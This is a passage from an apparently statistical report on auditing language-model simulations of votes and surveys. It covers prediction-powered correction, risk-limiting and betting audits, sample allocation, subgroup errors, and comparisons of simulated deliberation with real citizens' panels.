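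A correction based on 100 real answers, with a tuned weight on the simulated answers, brought the average error below 5 percent for three of the four methods and to 5.4 percent for the other. Some of the remaining error is probably the random error of a sample of 100. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly from the real answers. With these weights, the effective sample size grew by up to 14 percent for the diet question but only 1 to 6 percent for the opinion questions. When the simulated answers had full weight, the effective sample size shrank by 32 to 43 percent on average. The models were small ones from 2024, and current models may predict better.

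### Why most real answers should go to the correction

Organisers with a few hundred real votes could also train the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. This may improve the predictions, but it does not measure the bias that remains.

Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and the correction. Bias was lowest when they used 20 percent for fine-tuning and 80 percent for the correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to make the estimates more precise but also more biased, and the results varied more between runs. They recommend using 60 to 80 percent for the correction.

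In the running example, suppose 30 percent of the simulated votes are wrong and the organisers spend 200 of their 400 real votes on fine-tuning. That leaves half as many for the correction, so 1 − R² has to fall by half just to keep the same precision. The error rate would have to drop from 30 to about 12 percent, which is a lot to expect from fine-tuning on 200 votes.

The organisers can't avoid the choice by using all 400 votes both to train the model and to correct it, because a model may make hardly any errors on its own training answers, which leaves little to correct. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a Korean survey in which people rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. A model fine-tuned on 74 respondents predicted the answers of the rest. For false claims, the simulated average was 1.57 and the real one was 2.04. Correcting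 the simulation with the same 74 people moved its average only to 1.58.

The correction worked much better on a model that hadn't seen the 74 answers, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12. But with another prompt, the simulation's average was already 2.02, and the correction moved it away from the truth, to 2.11. A sample of 74 has its own random error, which can be larger than the bias of a good simulation. The organisers should still apply the correction, because they can't know without real answers whether their simulation's bias is small.

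### What one overall correction leaves wrong

An overall correction fixes the total but not the differences between groups. In the earlier example where the model swaps the support of the young and the old, the total is right, so the overall correction is about zero and both groups stay wrong by 30 points. Mozer shows that more real answers don't reduce this kind of error. When Krsteski and colleagues applied an overall correction to seven groups in the diet survey, the error fell in six of them but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent among women. To correct each group, the organisers have to use its own members' answers.

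Nor does prediction-powered inference by itself repair nonresponse, as Wei and Zhu warn.

### Mixing human and simulated participants

Social scientists use the same approach in experiments and call it the mixed subjects design. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) explains that the combined estimate targets the same quantity as an estimate from people alone. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software for applying the design to randomised experiments.

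Broska and colleagues also show how to decide how many interviews and simulated votes to pay for. Suppose an interview costs 20 dollars, a simulated vote costs 5 cents, and 15.5 percent of the simulated votes are wrong. The most precise estimate for the money then uses about 18 simulated votes per interview, so organisers with 400 interviews would simulate the votes of roughly 7,200 randomly chosen people for 360 dollars. Organisers who want only an estimate therefore don't need to simulate the whole register, which would cost 10,000 dollars, as much as 500 more interviews.

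*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, combined real choices with uncorrected simulated ones. It used data from a website where 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers scored each of the 67 policies by how often people chose it over another. They tested how well a small sample of the volunteers could reproduce the scores from all 267. With 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, the R² between the two lists of scores was about 30 percent. Fine-tuning a language model on those people's choices and adding its predictions for a fifth of the other volunteers raised the R² to about 75 percent.

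This is a much larger gain than in the surveys, but it measures something else. Thirteen people made only about 430 choices, so each policy came up about 13 times and its score was very noisy. A model that can predict which policies are generally popular can reduce much of that noise. With a quarter of the volunteers in the sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. R² here also compares the scores of policies, not the votes of individuals, and it would stay the same if the model made every score 10 points too high. The method may help find popular policies among many, but without a correction based on people whose data the model wasn't given, the organisers can't give a margin of error for any one policy's score.

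### Correcting while the answers come in

The intervals so far require the organisers to choose the sample size in advance. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) builds the correction into a betting test, in which the e-value is the gambler's money. The organisers can then stop sampling at any time.

The auditor draws people from the register one at a time, has the model predict each person's vote, and then decides by a random draw whether to ask the person. Let π be the chance of asking. If the auditor doesn't ask, the gambler's money changes by the usual factor for the predicted vote. If the auditor does ask, the money changes by

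(factor for the real vote − (1 − π) × factor for the predicted vote) / π.

With a stake of a tenth and a 20 percent chance of asking, the factors are:

| Simulated vote | Not asked | Asked, really for | Asked, really against |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Against | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If a person opposes the proposal but the model counts them as a supporter, the gambler's money grows by a tenth four times out of five and otherwise shrinks to a tenth of its value. The average factor is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as if the auditor always asked. The two averages match for every combination in the table, so wrong predictions can't raise the chance of confirming a wrong outcome above the limit.

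A larger stake requires a higher chance of asking each person, because otherwise a single surprise could make the gambler's money negative. The auditor has to ask at least 18 percent of the people drawn when the stake is a tenth, but only 2 percent when it is a hundredth.

If the simulation stays the same and the auditor interviews only a small share of the people drawn, the test needs about as many interviews as the untuned comparison audit. But the test allows the model to learn during the audit, as long as it predicts each answer before the person gives it, and the auditor can interview more people where its predictions are uncertain. Csillag and colleagues estimated how common diabetes is from a health questionnaire and the true diagnoses of about 1 percent of the people. The model improved with every diagnosis, and the interval was narrower than one from the diagnoses alone or from ordinary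 prediction-powered inference. Filling in the missing diagnoses with predictions gave an interval that missed the true rate.

To get an interval for support, the auditor runs a separate bet against each possible share, such as 48, 49 and 50 percent, and keeps the shares against which the gambler has less than 20 units. For bets like these, the resulting 95 percent interval stays valid however often the organisers check it and whenever they stop.

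### When to confirm and when to estimate

Confirming is better when the organisers only need to know whether they can act on the simulated outcome. The risk limit holds exactly even in a small sample, whereas the usual interval around a corrected estimate is approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

Estimating the vote share is better than auditing the simulated outcome when the share matters, or when the organisers have little reason to trust the simulated winner. If the simulation wrongly shows the proposal passing, an estimate can show that it would lose, but an audit can't.

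An estimate can also show who wins if its whole interval lies above or below 50 percent. Suppose real support is 55 percent, 15.5 percent of the simulated votes are wrong, and 400 people answer. The lower limit of the tuned estimate, at a 5 percent risk of error, will be above 50 percent about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent of the time using the real answers alone.

The organisers should decide beforehand which of the two results will count. If they run an audit at a 5 percent risk limit, fail to confirm the proposal, and then announce that it passes because the estimate's lower limit is above 50 percent, they give a losing proposal two chances to pass, and the combined risk of passing it wrongly can be as high as 10 percent. To keep both options open, they can allow a 2.5 percent risk for each.

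## Auditing a long series of simulated votes

An organisation that simulates 2,000 votes a year can't collect hundreds of real answers on each one. But it can audit a random sample of the votes and use the results to put an upper bound on the number of wrong outcomes in the whole series.

### From 60 questions to the whole series

Suppose the organisers pick 60 of the 2,000 questions at random, hold a real vote on each, and find that all 60 simulated outcomes were right. If a share p of all the simulated outcomes were wrong, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)^60, which is 5 percent when p is 4.9 percent. The organisers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the outcomes, or about 100 of the 2,000, are wrong. To lower the limit to 1 percent, they would have to check about 300 questions and find no errors. The length of the series hardly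 matters, so 60 questions would support the same percentage limit for two million votes.

Sixty real votes would cost too much, so the organisers will usually audit each outcome with a sample. At a 5 percent risk limit, an audit confirms a wrong outcome up to 5 percent of the time. The chance that it confirms a randomly drawn outcome is then at most 1 − 0.95p, which raises the limit on p only slightly. Unconfirmed outcomes do much more damage:

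| Result for 60 randomly drawn questions | Upper limit on the share of wrong outcomes |
|---|---|
| Real votes show that all 60 are right | 4.9 percent |
| Real votes show that 59 are right and 1 is wrong | 7.7 percent |
| Audits confirm all 60 | 5.1 percent |
| Audits confirm 54 and leave 6 unconfirmed | 20 percent |
| Audits confirm 48 and leave 12 unconfirmed | 32 percent |

The result in the fourth row can easily occur even if every outcome is right. With 55 percent real support and a maximum of 1,200 answers, a BRAVO audit fails to confirm a true winner about one time in ten. The organisers can't tell the six unconfirmed outcomes from wrong ones, so they have to count them as wrong. If they then hold real votes on the six and all prove right, the limit returns to 5.1 percent.

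They can also narrow the claim beforehand, for example to questions with a simulated margin of more than 20 points. A larger share of these audits should end in confirmation, but the result covers only those questions.

### Drawing the questions

The organisers should draw the questions only after they have fixed all the simulated outcomes. If staff knew which 60 questions the auditors would check, they could run a better model on those and neglect the other 1,940. The list used for the draw must also include every simulated vote, or the organisers could drop the doubtful ones beforehand. In a continuing series, they can close the list at the end of each month and draw from that month's outcomes.

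Colorado also selects the contests to audit after the vote. For its election on 4 November 2025, it selected them on 7 November, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Officials choose the contests and use dice only to select the ballots. To support a statement about a whole series of simulated votes, auditors have to choose the questions at random too.

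An audit can give questions with close simulated votes a higher chance of selection, because those results are more likely to be wrong. An error of 5 points can reverse a simulated result of 52 percent but not one of 70 percent. Election auditors use the same idea when they draw batches of ballots with probability proportional to the error each batch could contain. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reports that this method reduced the sample in a Santa Cruz County contest from about 13,000 ballots to 7,105.

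The organisers then have to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 votes are close, and they check 30 close votes and 30 clear ones. Six of the close outcomes are wrong and none of the clear ones. The error rate in the sample is 10 percent, but the estimate for the series is only 4 percent, because 20 percent of the 400 close votes is 80 wrong outcomes out of 2,000. This design gives less information about the clear votes. Even with no errors among the 30 checked, up to 9.5 percent of all the clear votes could still be wrong.

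When a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, the organisers should audit the outcome every time. Auditing questions at random gives any single question very little protection. The California paper describes, but does not recommend, a scheme in which officials count each race by hand with a fixed probability, perhaps higher for close races. If the organisers held a real vote on one question in ten, chosen at random, a wrong outcome would still have a 90 percent chance of standing.

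### Errors over many audits

Suppose the organisers audit 100 outcomes at a 5 percent risk limit, and 20 of them are wrong. The risk limit applies only to the wrong outcomes, so the audits confirm at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 of them on average. If each audit uses its own sample, the chance of confirming at least one wrong outcome can be as high as 64 percent.

The share of confirmed outcomes that are wrong depends on how often the simulation is right. If it gets 80 of 100 outcomes right, and the audits confirm 72 of those and one wrong outcome, about 1.4 percent of the confirmed outcomes are wrong. If it gets only 20 right, the audits might confirm 18 of those and four wrong outcomes, and about 18 percent of the confirmed outcomes would be wrong.

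To keep the chance of even one wrong confirmation below 5 percent, the organisers can test each of the 100 outcomes at 0.05 percent. Each audit then needs about two and a half times as many answers as it would at 5 percent. Testing several assertions about one outcome needs no such correction, because the outcome is confirmed only if every assertion passes.

### Asking the same people many questions

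If 100 audits take 600 answers each, the organisers can get the 60,000 answers from 3,000 people who answer 20 questions each. The people who answer a given question are still a random sample, so each audit keeps its risk limit. The average number of wrong confirmations also stays within the same limit, because averages add up even when the errors are related.

Wrong confirmations can come in clusters. Suppose 20 simulated outcomes are wrong, and the questions are so similar that each voter gives the same answer to all 20. A 5 percent risk limit then allows a 5 percent chance of confirming all 20 outcomes and a 95 percent chance of confirming none.

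Using the same people for every audit weakens the conclusion about the series. If they answer all 60 audited questions and the audits confirm every outcome, the organisers can be only about 90 percent confident, in the worst case, that fewer than 4.9 percent of the outcomes are wrong. To regain 95 percent confidence, the organisers can audit each question at a 2.5 percent risk limit and accept an upper limit of about 6 percent on the share of wrong outcomes. Nonresponse can also bias the audits of all the questions at once.

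The closest question determines how many people the organisers have to ask. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) likewise base the number of ballots on the closest audited contest. Organisers can shorten the questionnaire as they confirm the easier outcomes.

*Auditing a collection of races simultaneously* (Stark, 2009) presents a single test for several races. For each batch of ballots, auditors divide the error in each race by that race's margin and keep only the largest result. If the largest results from all batches add up to less than 1, every reported winner is right. In an example with three races, 120,000 ballots and a 25 percent risk limit, auditors would read about 11,400 ballots in the joint audit. With separate audits, they would read about 28,000 for the same overall guarantee, or about 18,600 if each audit had its own 25 percent limit.

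This works because scanners make few errors. With simulated votes, keeping only each person's worst error would prevent most errors from cancelling. If 7.5 percent of the simulated votes on each of ten questions were overstatements, and these were unrelated across questions, 54 percent of people would have at least one overstatement. The test would then fail even if all ten outcomes were right. Separate tests on a shared sample are therefore better.

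### How many people a simulation is worth

Past questions with real answers can also show how far to trust a simulation on a question nobody has answered yet. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) do this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* by limiting the number of simulated answers they count.

Suppose the model predicts 55 percent support and the real figure is 49. With 200,000 simulated answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.2 points, so the interval misses the truth. With 100 simulated answers, the margin is almost 10 points and the interval contains it. The method looks for the largest number that still gives honest intervals:

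1. Collect past questions with real answers, and simulate many answers to each.
2. For each number k, compute an interval for every past question from its first k simulated answers. The interval is the simulated average ± z × s × √(C/k). Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent intervals, s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, and C is a widening factor, which was 2 in the experiments.
3. Find the share of past questions whose real average lies outside the interval.
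4. Choose the largest k for which this share is at most 2.5 percent, both at k and at every smaller number.
5. For a new question, simulate k answers and report the interval.

Step 4 uses half of the allowed 5 percent because the real averages come from samples and so have errors too. When an interval misses the true value, about half of the time the sample average falls on the side of that value away from the interval, so it is also outside the interval. The rest of the time, the sample average may fall inside the interval and hide the miss.

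With m past questions, the proof guarantees that the intervals contain the truth with probability at least 0.95 − √(2/m). For the 231 opinion questions that Huang and colleagues used to choose k, the guarantee is only about 86 percent. On questions they had held back, the measured error rates were close to or below the target.

They interpret k divided by C as the number of people the model is worth. A model might behave as if it contained a small random group of people and returned one member's answer each time. Endless questioning would then reveal the group's average, which could still differ from the population's. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on opinion questions from Pew's panel. All eight models tested were worth about 20 or fewer at predicting how pupils would answer school mathematics questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be worth more.

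The figure of 58 is probably too high, because the experiments used a more cautious interval formula than the one above. With 116 simulated answers, that formula gives an interval that extends at least 0.36 to each side on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary interval from 58 real people would extend at most 0.26.

The guarantee holds on average over all the questions, so relying on it to announce winners is risky. Suppose the intervals miss the truth on 5 of 100 questions, and only 20 of the intervals lie entirely above or below 50 percent. If the organisers announce winners for those 20 questions, all five misses could be among them, and up to a quarter of the announcements could be wrong.

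Huang and colleagues also assume that the old and new questions are random draws from the same pool. This holds when organisers audit a random sample of questions from a series, so they can use the human answers to those questions to choose k for the rest. It doesn't hold for a proposal unlike anything in the series.

### Which questions need the most human answers

If the organisers can afford some human answers to every question, they have to decide how to divide them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, assign more answers to questions on which the simulation helps least. They measure this by the rectification difficulty,

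A = variance of (real answer − λ × simulated answer),

where λ is the best tuning weight. A corrected estimate from n human answers has a variance of A/n. In a close yes-or-no vote, A is about 0.25 if the simulation is useless and about 0.13 if it gets 15.5 percent of individual votes wrong.

A question can be difficult even if the model is accurate on it. If a model's only error is to rate everything one point too high, A is zero. If the model gives everyone the average answer, the total is right but the simulation doesn't make the estimate any more precise.

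Their method has five main steps:

1. Calculate A for past questions that have both real and simulated answers.
2. Convert the wording of each question into numbers with a language model, and fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of A from them.
3. Predict A for the new questions.
4. Give each new question a number of human answers proportional to √(wA/c), where w is its importance and c is the cost of an answer.
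5. Collect the answers and calculate the corrected estimates, with tuning weights based on the new data.

For two equally important questions with difficulties of 0.25 and 0.13, the rule assigns about 580 of 1,000 answers to the harder one and 420 to the other.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on a set of behavioural questions with GPT-4o twins and on a 2024 American election survey simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with an ordinary survey that collects the same number of answers to every question:

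| | Behavioural questions | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 68 | 133 |
| Questions on which the simulation didn't help | 26 | 40 |
| Cut in squared error from the correction alone | 3.6 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Cut with predicted difficulties | 11.4 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Cut if the difficulties were known | 14.5 percent | 17.1 percent |

A cut of 11.4 percent is equivalent to about 13 percent more human answers. One of the 40 unhelpful simulations was of the 2024 presidential vote. The model predicted nearly the same vote for everyone, even though the profiles included party registration. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences.

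Difficulty seems to be a stable property of a question. Difficulties measured in earlier rounds of the behavioural survey had a correlation of 0.99 with those from a later round. A regression trained only on the election survey still cut the error on the behavioural questions by 9.6 percent. But using a third of 2,000 answers for a pilot survey to measure the difficulties made the error 4.6 percent larger than in the ordinary survey.

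The gains would probably be smaller in a series of yes-or-no votes. The tested questions had different answer scales, so the answers varied by very different amounts even before any simulation. In close yes-or-no votes, the variance of the answers is always near 0.25. If half of the questions had a difficulty of 0.25 and half had 0.13, the best allocation would cut the squared error by only about 2.5 percent compared with an equal split.

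To confirm a winner, an audit needs a number of answers proportional to A/d², where A is the question's difficulty and d is the margin, measured as the distance between real support and one half. Doubling the margin therefore reduces this number more than halving the difficulty does. Since nobody knows d beforehand, the organisers can run sequential audits on all the questions and move the remaining interviews to those still unconfirmed.

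Like the method of Huang and colleagues, this method assumes that new questions resemble old ones, but it does less harm here if that assumption is wrong. The final estimates rely on new human answers, so bad predictions of difficulty make the estimates less precise but leave their intervals valid. If every prediction is within a factor of two of the true difficulty, the squared error is at most 12.5 percent larger than with the ideal allocation.

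### After a model update or a change in opinion

A confirmed outcome remains confirmed when the developer updates the model, because the evidence came from real voters. But the limit on the share of wrong outcomes applies only to the series the organisers sampled, so they can't carry it over. Tigre and Souto similarly restrict their diagnostic results to a specific type of question, model version, prompt, population and time. If any of these changes, the organisers should start a new series and draw new questions from it.

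Pooling results from before and after a model update could hide a sudden drop in accuracy. Suppose all 50 outcomes audited before the update were right, and 3 of the 10 audited after it were wrong. The pooled error rate is only 5 percent, but the new model's error rate appears to be closer to 30 percent.

Organisers can compare two versions of a model by asking fewer people than they would need to audit each one. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* gives a method for deciding whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or left its accuracy unchanged within a tolerance. If both versions predict the same vote for a person, they are both right or both wrong, so the organisers don't have to ask that person. If the versions differ on only 2 percent of the voters, individual accuracy can't have changed by more than 2 percentage points.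 However, a version that gets more individual votes right can still get the total wrong if its remaining errors cancel out less.

A confirmed outcome can go out of date as opinion changes. A 3-point fall, like the one in President Trump's approval that Pew's simulation missed, would reverse a vote with 52 percent support but not one with 55 percent. When the organisers announce an outcome, they should set a date for repeating the audit, and choose an earlier date if the topic is in the news.

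Auditors can also start by confirming that support is above 53 percent, so that the proposal would still have a majority after a 3-point fall. If real support is 60 percent, this takes about 300 answers, instead of 150 for an ordinary audit. If it is 55 percent, this takes about 3,700 instead of 600, and repeating the ordinary audit several times would take fewer.

To find out why a simulation has become less accurate, the organisers can put some of the old questions to a new random sample of voters and simulate the answers again. If only the real answers have changed, the simulation doesn't reflect a change in opinion. If only the simulated answers have changed, the cause is the model or the prompt.

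## Which errors an audit finds and which it cannot find

An audit tests a single statement, such as "more voters support the proposal than oppose it". If that statement is true, the audit will still confirm it when the simulation is wrong in many other ways. The audit can catch an error only if the error changes the winner and the people in the sample can give the answer the simulation was meant to predict. The calculations below assume that everyone in the sample answers and that nobody lets a model answer for them.

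### When the simulated winner is wrong

An audit catches an error that clearly changes the winner, whatever caused it. The model may have learned from old news, the prompt may be badly worded, or a member of staff may have altered the file. The test works the same way in each case, because its evidence is the real votes. Suppose the simulation gives the proposal 55 percent and the gambler bets on that share at a 5 percent risk limit. The table gives the chance that the audit ever confirms the proposal, even with no maximum sample:

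| Real support | Chance of confirming the proposal |
|---|---|
| 43 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 47 percent | 1 in 700 |
| 49 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 49.8 percent | 4 percent |
| 50.2 percent | 6 percent |
| 51 percent | 17 percent |

Pew Research Center found a real case with the same simulated share. In April 2026, 55 percent of its digital twins thought the war with Iran would leave the Iranian people worse off, but only 36 percent of real adults did. An audit would have had less than one chance in a hundred million of confirming that a majority thought so. If the organisers had also put half a unit on the opposite claim, with the same stake of a tenth, they would have needed about 160 answers on average to confirm that there was no such majority.

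The test doesn't identify the cause of an error, but the answers may contain clues. In this case, nearly all of the error came from Democrats. In the simulation, 94 percent of them expected Iranians to be worse off, compared with 56 percent of real Democrats.

A wrong winner in a very close vote is much harder to find. With 50.2 percent support, the proposal passes by 800 votes out of 200,000, and with 49.8 percent it fails by 800. In both cases the audit will almost certainly leave the simulated outcome unconfirmed, so the organisers learn almost nothing about who won. A gambler who knew that real support was 50.2 percent could choose a better stake, but would still need about 375,000 answers on average. That is more than there are voters, so holding the real vote would be cheaper.

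Checking a very close result takes a large sample even when the records are accurate. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) considers a contest in Tasmania in which about 0.02 percent of the ballots separated the last two candidates. Auditors comparing paper ballots with their electronic records would need to check roughly 16,000 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit, provided they found no errors. If 15 percent of the records were wrong, as with a good simulation, the formula for comparison audits would require tens of millions of answers, so the auditors would have to ask every voter.

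### The right winner with the wrong share

In the same April survey, President Trump's approval was 46 percent in the simulation and 34 percent among real adults. An audit could have confirmed with very few people that a majority did not approve. It would need about 130 answers on average if the gambler bets on the simulated figure of 54 percent not approving, and about 60 if the gambler happens to bet on the real figure of 66 percent. In both cases the audit confirms the outcome but leaves the simulated share 12 points off.

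The same answers could have exposed the error. If 34 percent of 130 people approve, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 42 percent, which excludes the simulated 46. The audit misses the wrong share because it tests only for a majority. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) proposes stopping the count once there is strong evidence of who won, so that officials can announce the winner without a full tally.

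Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that an auditor can also test whether the margin is at least as large as announced. This protects against an exaggerated victory, but it would not have revealed Pew's error, because the simulated margin was 8 points and the real one was 32. A sample of about 100 people could have correctly confirmed that the margin was at least 8 points. To find errors in both directions, the organisers need to estimate the share or use an equivalence test.

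A simulation can be far off on vote shares and still often predict the right winner. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions with two options each and compared their answers with national surveys. The simulated shares were off by 31 percentage points on average, but the simulated majority matched the real one on five of the eight questions. On housing support, for example, 98 percent of the simulated people and 53 percent of the real ones preferred the same option.

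An error in the simulated share may do no harm if the organisers only need a yes-or-no decision, but it matters if they publish the share as a measure of enthusiasm or use it to track a trend. Audits of Pew's simulation in January and April would have confirmed the same outcome both times without revealing that real approval had fallen.

### Errors in groups that cancel

A simulation can even have the exact total and be wrong about everyone who makes it up. Suppose half of the 200,000 voters are under 50, and the model predicts a divide between the generations that doesn't exist:

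| Voters | Simulated support | Real support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 65 percent | 55 percent | 10 points too high |
| 50 and over | 45 percent | 55 percent | 10 points too low |
| All | 55 percent | 55 percent | None |

A polling audit would confirm the proposal after about 600 answers on average. A comparison audit would confirm it too, because the average overstatement is zero overall, although it is 0.10 among younger voters and −0.10 among older ones. The organisers might then announce that the proposal passes against the wishes of older voters, when most of them support it.

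Errors of this kind are common in real simulations. The totals in the simulation by Morris and colleagues were off by 6.6 points on average, but its results were off by 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. Their model made each party's supporters too evenly divided, while Pew's simulation often made them too one-sided. On whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, Pew's simulation was 29 points too high among Republicans and 9 points too low among Democrats, which left an error of 10 points in the total. Both kinds of error tend to cancel in the total because they usually run in opposite directions in the two parties.

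Totals can also hide errors in small groups. According to Pew Research Center, 97 percent of the simulated Hispanic adults said they were likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42 percent of real ones. Among everyone else, the figures were 22 percent for simulated adults and 25 percent for real ones. If Hispanic adults make up a sixth of the population, the simulated total is only about 7 points too high, and the claim that most adults won't follow the tournament is still correct.

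A simulation can get even the direction of a difference between groups wrong. The survey by Jang and colleagues allowed 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether older people favoured an option more than younger ones. The simulation had the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Tigre and Souto list a similar problem in *Out of One, Many*. The overall correlation between simulated and real votes there was at least 0.90, but it was only about 0.02 among independents in 2020.

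### How many people each group needs

To find the errors in the two-group example, the organisers have to compare real and simulated support within each age group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, the number of people they need in a group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / D²,

where p is the group's support and D is the error. When support is near one half, this is about 2 / D². A 10-point error therefore takes just under 200 people per group, or 400 in all. The polling audit would already have about 300 from each age group, so the organisers would only have to split the answers they had. If they compared each person with their own simulated vote, and 15.5 percent of those votes were wrong, about 120 people per group would be enough.

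Smaller groups are the real difficulty, because a random sample of all voters contains few of their members:

| Error in the group's share | People needed in the group | Random sample needed if the group is 10 percent of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 500 |
| 10 points | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 800 | 8,000 |

Drawing extra names from the small group avoids most of this work, but the organisers then have to give those people less weight when they calculate the total.

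These sample sizes are meant to expose an error, so finding none doesn't confirm the group's share, just as "no significant difference" doesn't confirm a total. To show that the share is within 3 points of the simulated one, the organisers would need about 2,350 people in every group. They should also choose the groups beforehand, because each extra group they test adds another chance of a false alarm.

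Even a few real answers from a group may be a better guide than the simulation. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey. In 61 percent of cases, the average answer of two randomly chosen people was closer to the population's average than the simulated answer was. With 16 people, this rose to more than 86 percent.

### Votes that nobody can cast today

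Some simulations predict how people would vote under conditions that don't exist. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests that language models could vote for small investors, and eventually do so as if each investor had far more time and knowledge. Leike's simulated mini-publics are meant to show what citizens would decide after a debate. An audit can't check either prediction against a random sample of current voters, however large, because those voters haven't studied the question or debated it.

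Such an audit can even confirm the wrong prediction. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for four days in 2019. The share of Republican participants who wanted the United States to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 percent at the start to 34 percent at the end. The control group, which stayed at home, changed very little.

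Suppose one model had predicted that 65 percent of Republicans would hold this view after deliberating, and another had correctly predicted 34 percent. An auditor who polled about 70 Republicans without any deliberation could have confirmed the first model's majority, and the second model's prediction would have looked badly wrong.

Accuracy about present opinions is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict considered ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave five language models the profiles of the people who went to Dallas and asked for their opinions before and after a balanced briefing. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile towards the other party. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, DeepSeek V3's hardly changed, and the other three models' personas became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile.

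The comparison is harsher on the personas than it looks, because they only read a text while the people spent four days talking. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so DeepSeek's personas may have reacted much as human readers would. It is harder to defend another result, in which the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess.

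A future vote raises a similar problem, since nobody can yet say how they will feel next year. The organisers can date the prediction and ask a new sample at the time of the vote. Until then, an audit of present opinion supports the prediction only on the assumption that opinion won't change much.

When people can't be asked, there may never be a real answer to compare with the simulated one. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to simulate people from the past, future attitudes and hard-to-reach groups because a model was accurate elsewhere. They object that agreement in one setting can't rule out a systematic error in another. If only part of the population is out of reach, the organisers can at least calculate the worst case. For example, if 10 percent of the voters can't be asked, the proposal is certain to pass only if more than 55.6 percent of the others support it.

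### Auditing against a group that deliberates

The direct way to check a simulated deliberation, as Leike suggested, is to compare it with a real mini-public. Its participants vote in private after the debate, and the audit uses these votes in place of the ordinary answers.

In 2017, South Korea had 471 citizens deliberate on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They voted by 59.5 to 40.5 percent to resume (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Jang and colleagues later simulated the process with six language models. For each model, they created 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents, had them read both sides' arguments, and let them debate in groups of six.

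Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after the information stage and 59.2 percent after the final three-day session. In the simulations, it ended between 31 and 49 percent, so all six models produced the wrong majority. When asked directly about the real panel's recommendation, every model gave the correct answer, that the panel had recommended resuming.

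The debate seems to have contributed little. When the agents could see only their own earlier statements, the final shares differed by at most 9 points from those in the debates. An auditor might have found the debates convincing, but the real group's votes would not have confirmed the simulated outcome.

In this case, a survey of people who hadn't deliberated would have given the same warning, because the real group's opinion moved by only about 2 points. On the refugee question, such a survey would have misled the auditor. The organisers can't know beforehand whether a survey like this will be misleading.

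A deliberating sample also needs to be larger than an ordinary one, because people who talk to each other influence each other's votes. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each discussion group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. The groups in Dallas had about 13 members, so if ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.6, and an audit that would need 600 answers from an ordinary sample needs about 960. In a betting test, the auditor should treat each discussion group's average as one score. If all the groups hear the same experts, adding participants can't show whether other experts would have led them to a different decision.

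Another weakness is that the samples include only people who were willing to take part. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, reports that the Korean organisers surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were interested, and chose 500. Allowing for those who dropped out, the participation rate was about 28 percent at best, far too low for the strict rule. The majority for resuming would disappear if everyone else, after deliberating, were about 13 points less favourable than the participants. In the American case, 526 people went to Dallas, and Participedia reports 2,741 completed first questionnaires.

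Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the cost at £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people, or roughly £3,000 a person, so 960 participants would cost about £2.9 million. A smaller group can confirm only a clear result. At a 5 percent risk limit, at least 32 of 50 members, or 139 of 250, would have to support the proposal, if we ignore the correlation within discussion groups.

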